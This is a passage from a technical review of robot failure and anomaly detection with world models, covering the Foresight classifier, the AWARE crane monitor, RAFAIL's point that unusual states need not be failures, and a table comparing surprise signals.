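*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model differently. It keeps the encoder of the action-conditioned V-JEPA 2 frozen and trains a new predictor on robot runs. At each step, the predictor computes the latent features that should follow from the robot's planned actions. A small transformer takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.

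This detector is a classifier trained on complete runs labelled as successes or failures. It doesn't compute a surprise score by subtracting a prediction from an outcome. Its threshold varies over time and is set on held-out successful runs, using a form of conformal prediction that controls false alarms over a whole run.

The tests used simulated household and tabletop tasks of very different lengths. Each cell gives AUROC and then balanced accuracy.

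| Detector | Training runs | LIBERO-Long (253 steps) | ManiSkill-Long (1,484 steps) | BEHAVIOR-1K (8,557 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Successes and failures | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.78 |
| SAFE | Successes and failures | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| RND | Successes | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Gauge | Successes | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
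| FAIL-Detect | Successes | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

SAFE uses the internal features of the robot's policy, and Gauge uses the latent states of a video world model. RND and FAIL-Detect estimate how far a run departs from successful ones. On the shortest tasks, these four and Foresight have nearly the same AUROC. On the longest tasks, SAFE and Foresight are ahead. Both learned from labeled failures, which suggests that the labels account for part of Foresight's advantage. Gauge also uses a world model but had no failure labels, and its AUROC fell to 0.61.

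The balanced accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the false-alarm target where it did best. They also didn't include the same world model's ordinary prediction error as a baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier improves on surprise.

On real robot arms, Foresight had the highest AUROC in three of four settings, at 0.87 to 0.93. When trained on runs of the policy π0.5, it scored 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT, but when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 it scored only 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suspect that π0.5 recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT does not. For example, if π0.5 misses the first toy in a sequence, it may pick up the second and then return to the first. A detector trained only on ACT runs may classify this recovery as a failure.

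### AWARE and the failing crane motor

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* uses cameras to monitor a model crane, for sites where an operator can't access the machine's own sensors. It estimates the crane's joint positions and the operator's commands from the images. Its world model was trained in a simulator that randomly varied properties such as motor strength.

AWARE computes two scores. The first is how far a vector that describes the crane's current dynamics has moved from its normal value. An estimator infers this vector. The second score is the normalised prediction error described earlier. The normal range for both scores comes from ten fault-free runs of the real crane.

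The simulator varied motor strength between 50% and 150%, so the world model can predict a crane with a weak motor quite well when given a dynamics vector that describes the weak motor. AWARE instead gives the model the healthy crane's dynamics vector, rather than the current estimate, to keep the prediction error from vanishing. Collisions weren't among the properties the simulator varied, so of the two scores, only the prediction error is designed to detect them.

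Five people operated the crane in 240 runs. Of these, 80 were normal, 40 had a collision and 120 had one motor slowed to between 75% and 0% of its normal speed. A normal run counted as correctly classified only if it had no alarm, and a faulty run only if an alarm occurred during the fault. AWARE classified runs 3% better than the strongest baseline with accurate motion-capture data, and 26% better with noisy camera estimates. In the noisy condition, AWARE's decoded dynamics vector identified the slowed motor in 88% of cases.

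The baselines that performed worse include the calibrated simulator, detectors built on large vision or language models, and ordinary world models without the dynamics estimator. An isolation forest had an average precision of 0.29 with motion capture and 0.16 with cameras, where random scores get 0.17. The average precision of AESOP, one of the large-model methods, fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

Average precision covers all thresholds, and for F1, the other measure, the researchers chose thresholds on validation runs that included faults. In use, an operator would have to set both thresholds from normal operation alone. The researchers also left out runs in which a camera was blocked or the load was out of its view, so the results don't cover failures of the monitoring system itself.

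### Unusual states that are not failures

The robot studies judge detectors by whether they catch failures or faults, but a surprise score responds to anything unfamiliar to the model. *RAFAIL* (2026) objects that an unusual state is not in itself a failure. In one recorded run, the cable-handling robot's predicted uncertainty rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable because such attempts were rare in the training data, although none of them was a failure. The robot later dropped the cable and failed the task, but the uncertainty returned to normal once the cable was out of view.

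Labels reduce this problem for failures that resemble the labelled ones. But they require someone to anticipate what will go wrong, which surprise-based detection was meant to avoid. A robot could use both scores, slowing down or asking for help when surprise is high and stopping when a trained failure score is high.

### The signals in one table

The times in microseconds come from the follow-up study and apply to low-dimensional states. With images, running the encoder usually takes much longer than computing the score.

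| Signal | What it compares | Needs the next observation? | Response to chance in the world | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Predicted and observed outcome | Yes | Stays high unless divided by an accurate predicted spread | Altered dynamics, objects that jump | Slow sensor drift, delayed observations, details absent from the features | 0.6 µs for one network, 222 µs for PEDM |
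| KL surprise | Latent distribution before and after the observation | Yes | High for every random event that the code records | Large visual changes, a door that fails to open | Faint noise, changes that the encoder ignores | One pass through the small prior network |
| Predicted uncertainty | Nothing; it is the spread that the model predicts | No | High wherever normal outcomes vary | Unfamiliar recent history | A change that has not yet affected the model's input | No extra pass if the model already predicts a spread |
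| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictions of the same outcome | No | Fades as training data accumulate | Unfamiliar actions and states | Changed dynamics in familiar states, such as the slippery road | 2.9 µs, and several networks to train |
| Density of single states | A state and the training states | No, if it scores a predicted state | Low if the random outcomes were common in training | Shifted or corrupted readings | Delayed observations, abnormal transitions between normal states | 0.04 µs (Mahalanobis) to 38 µs (kernel density) |
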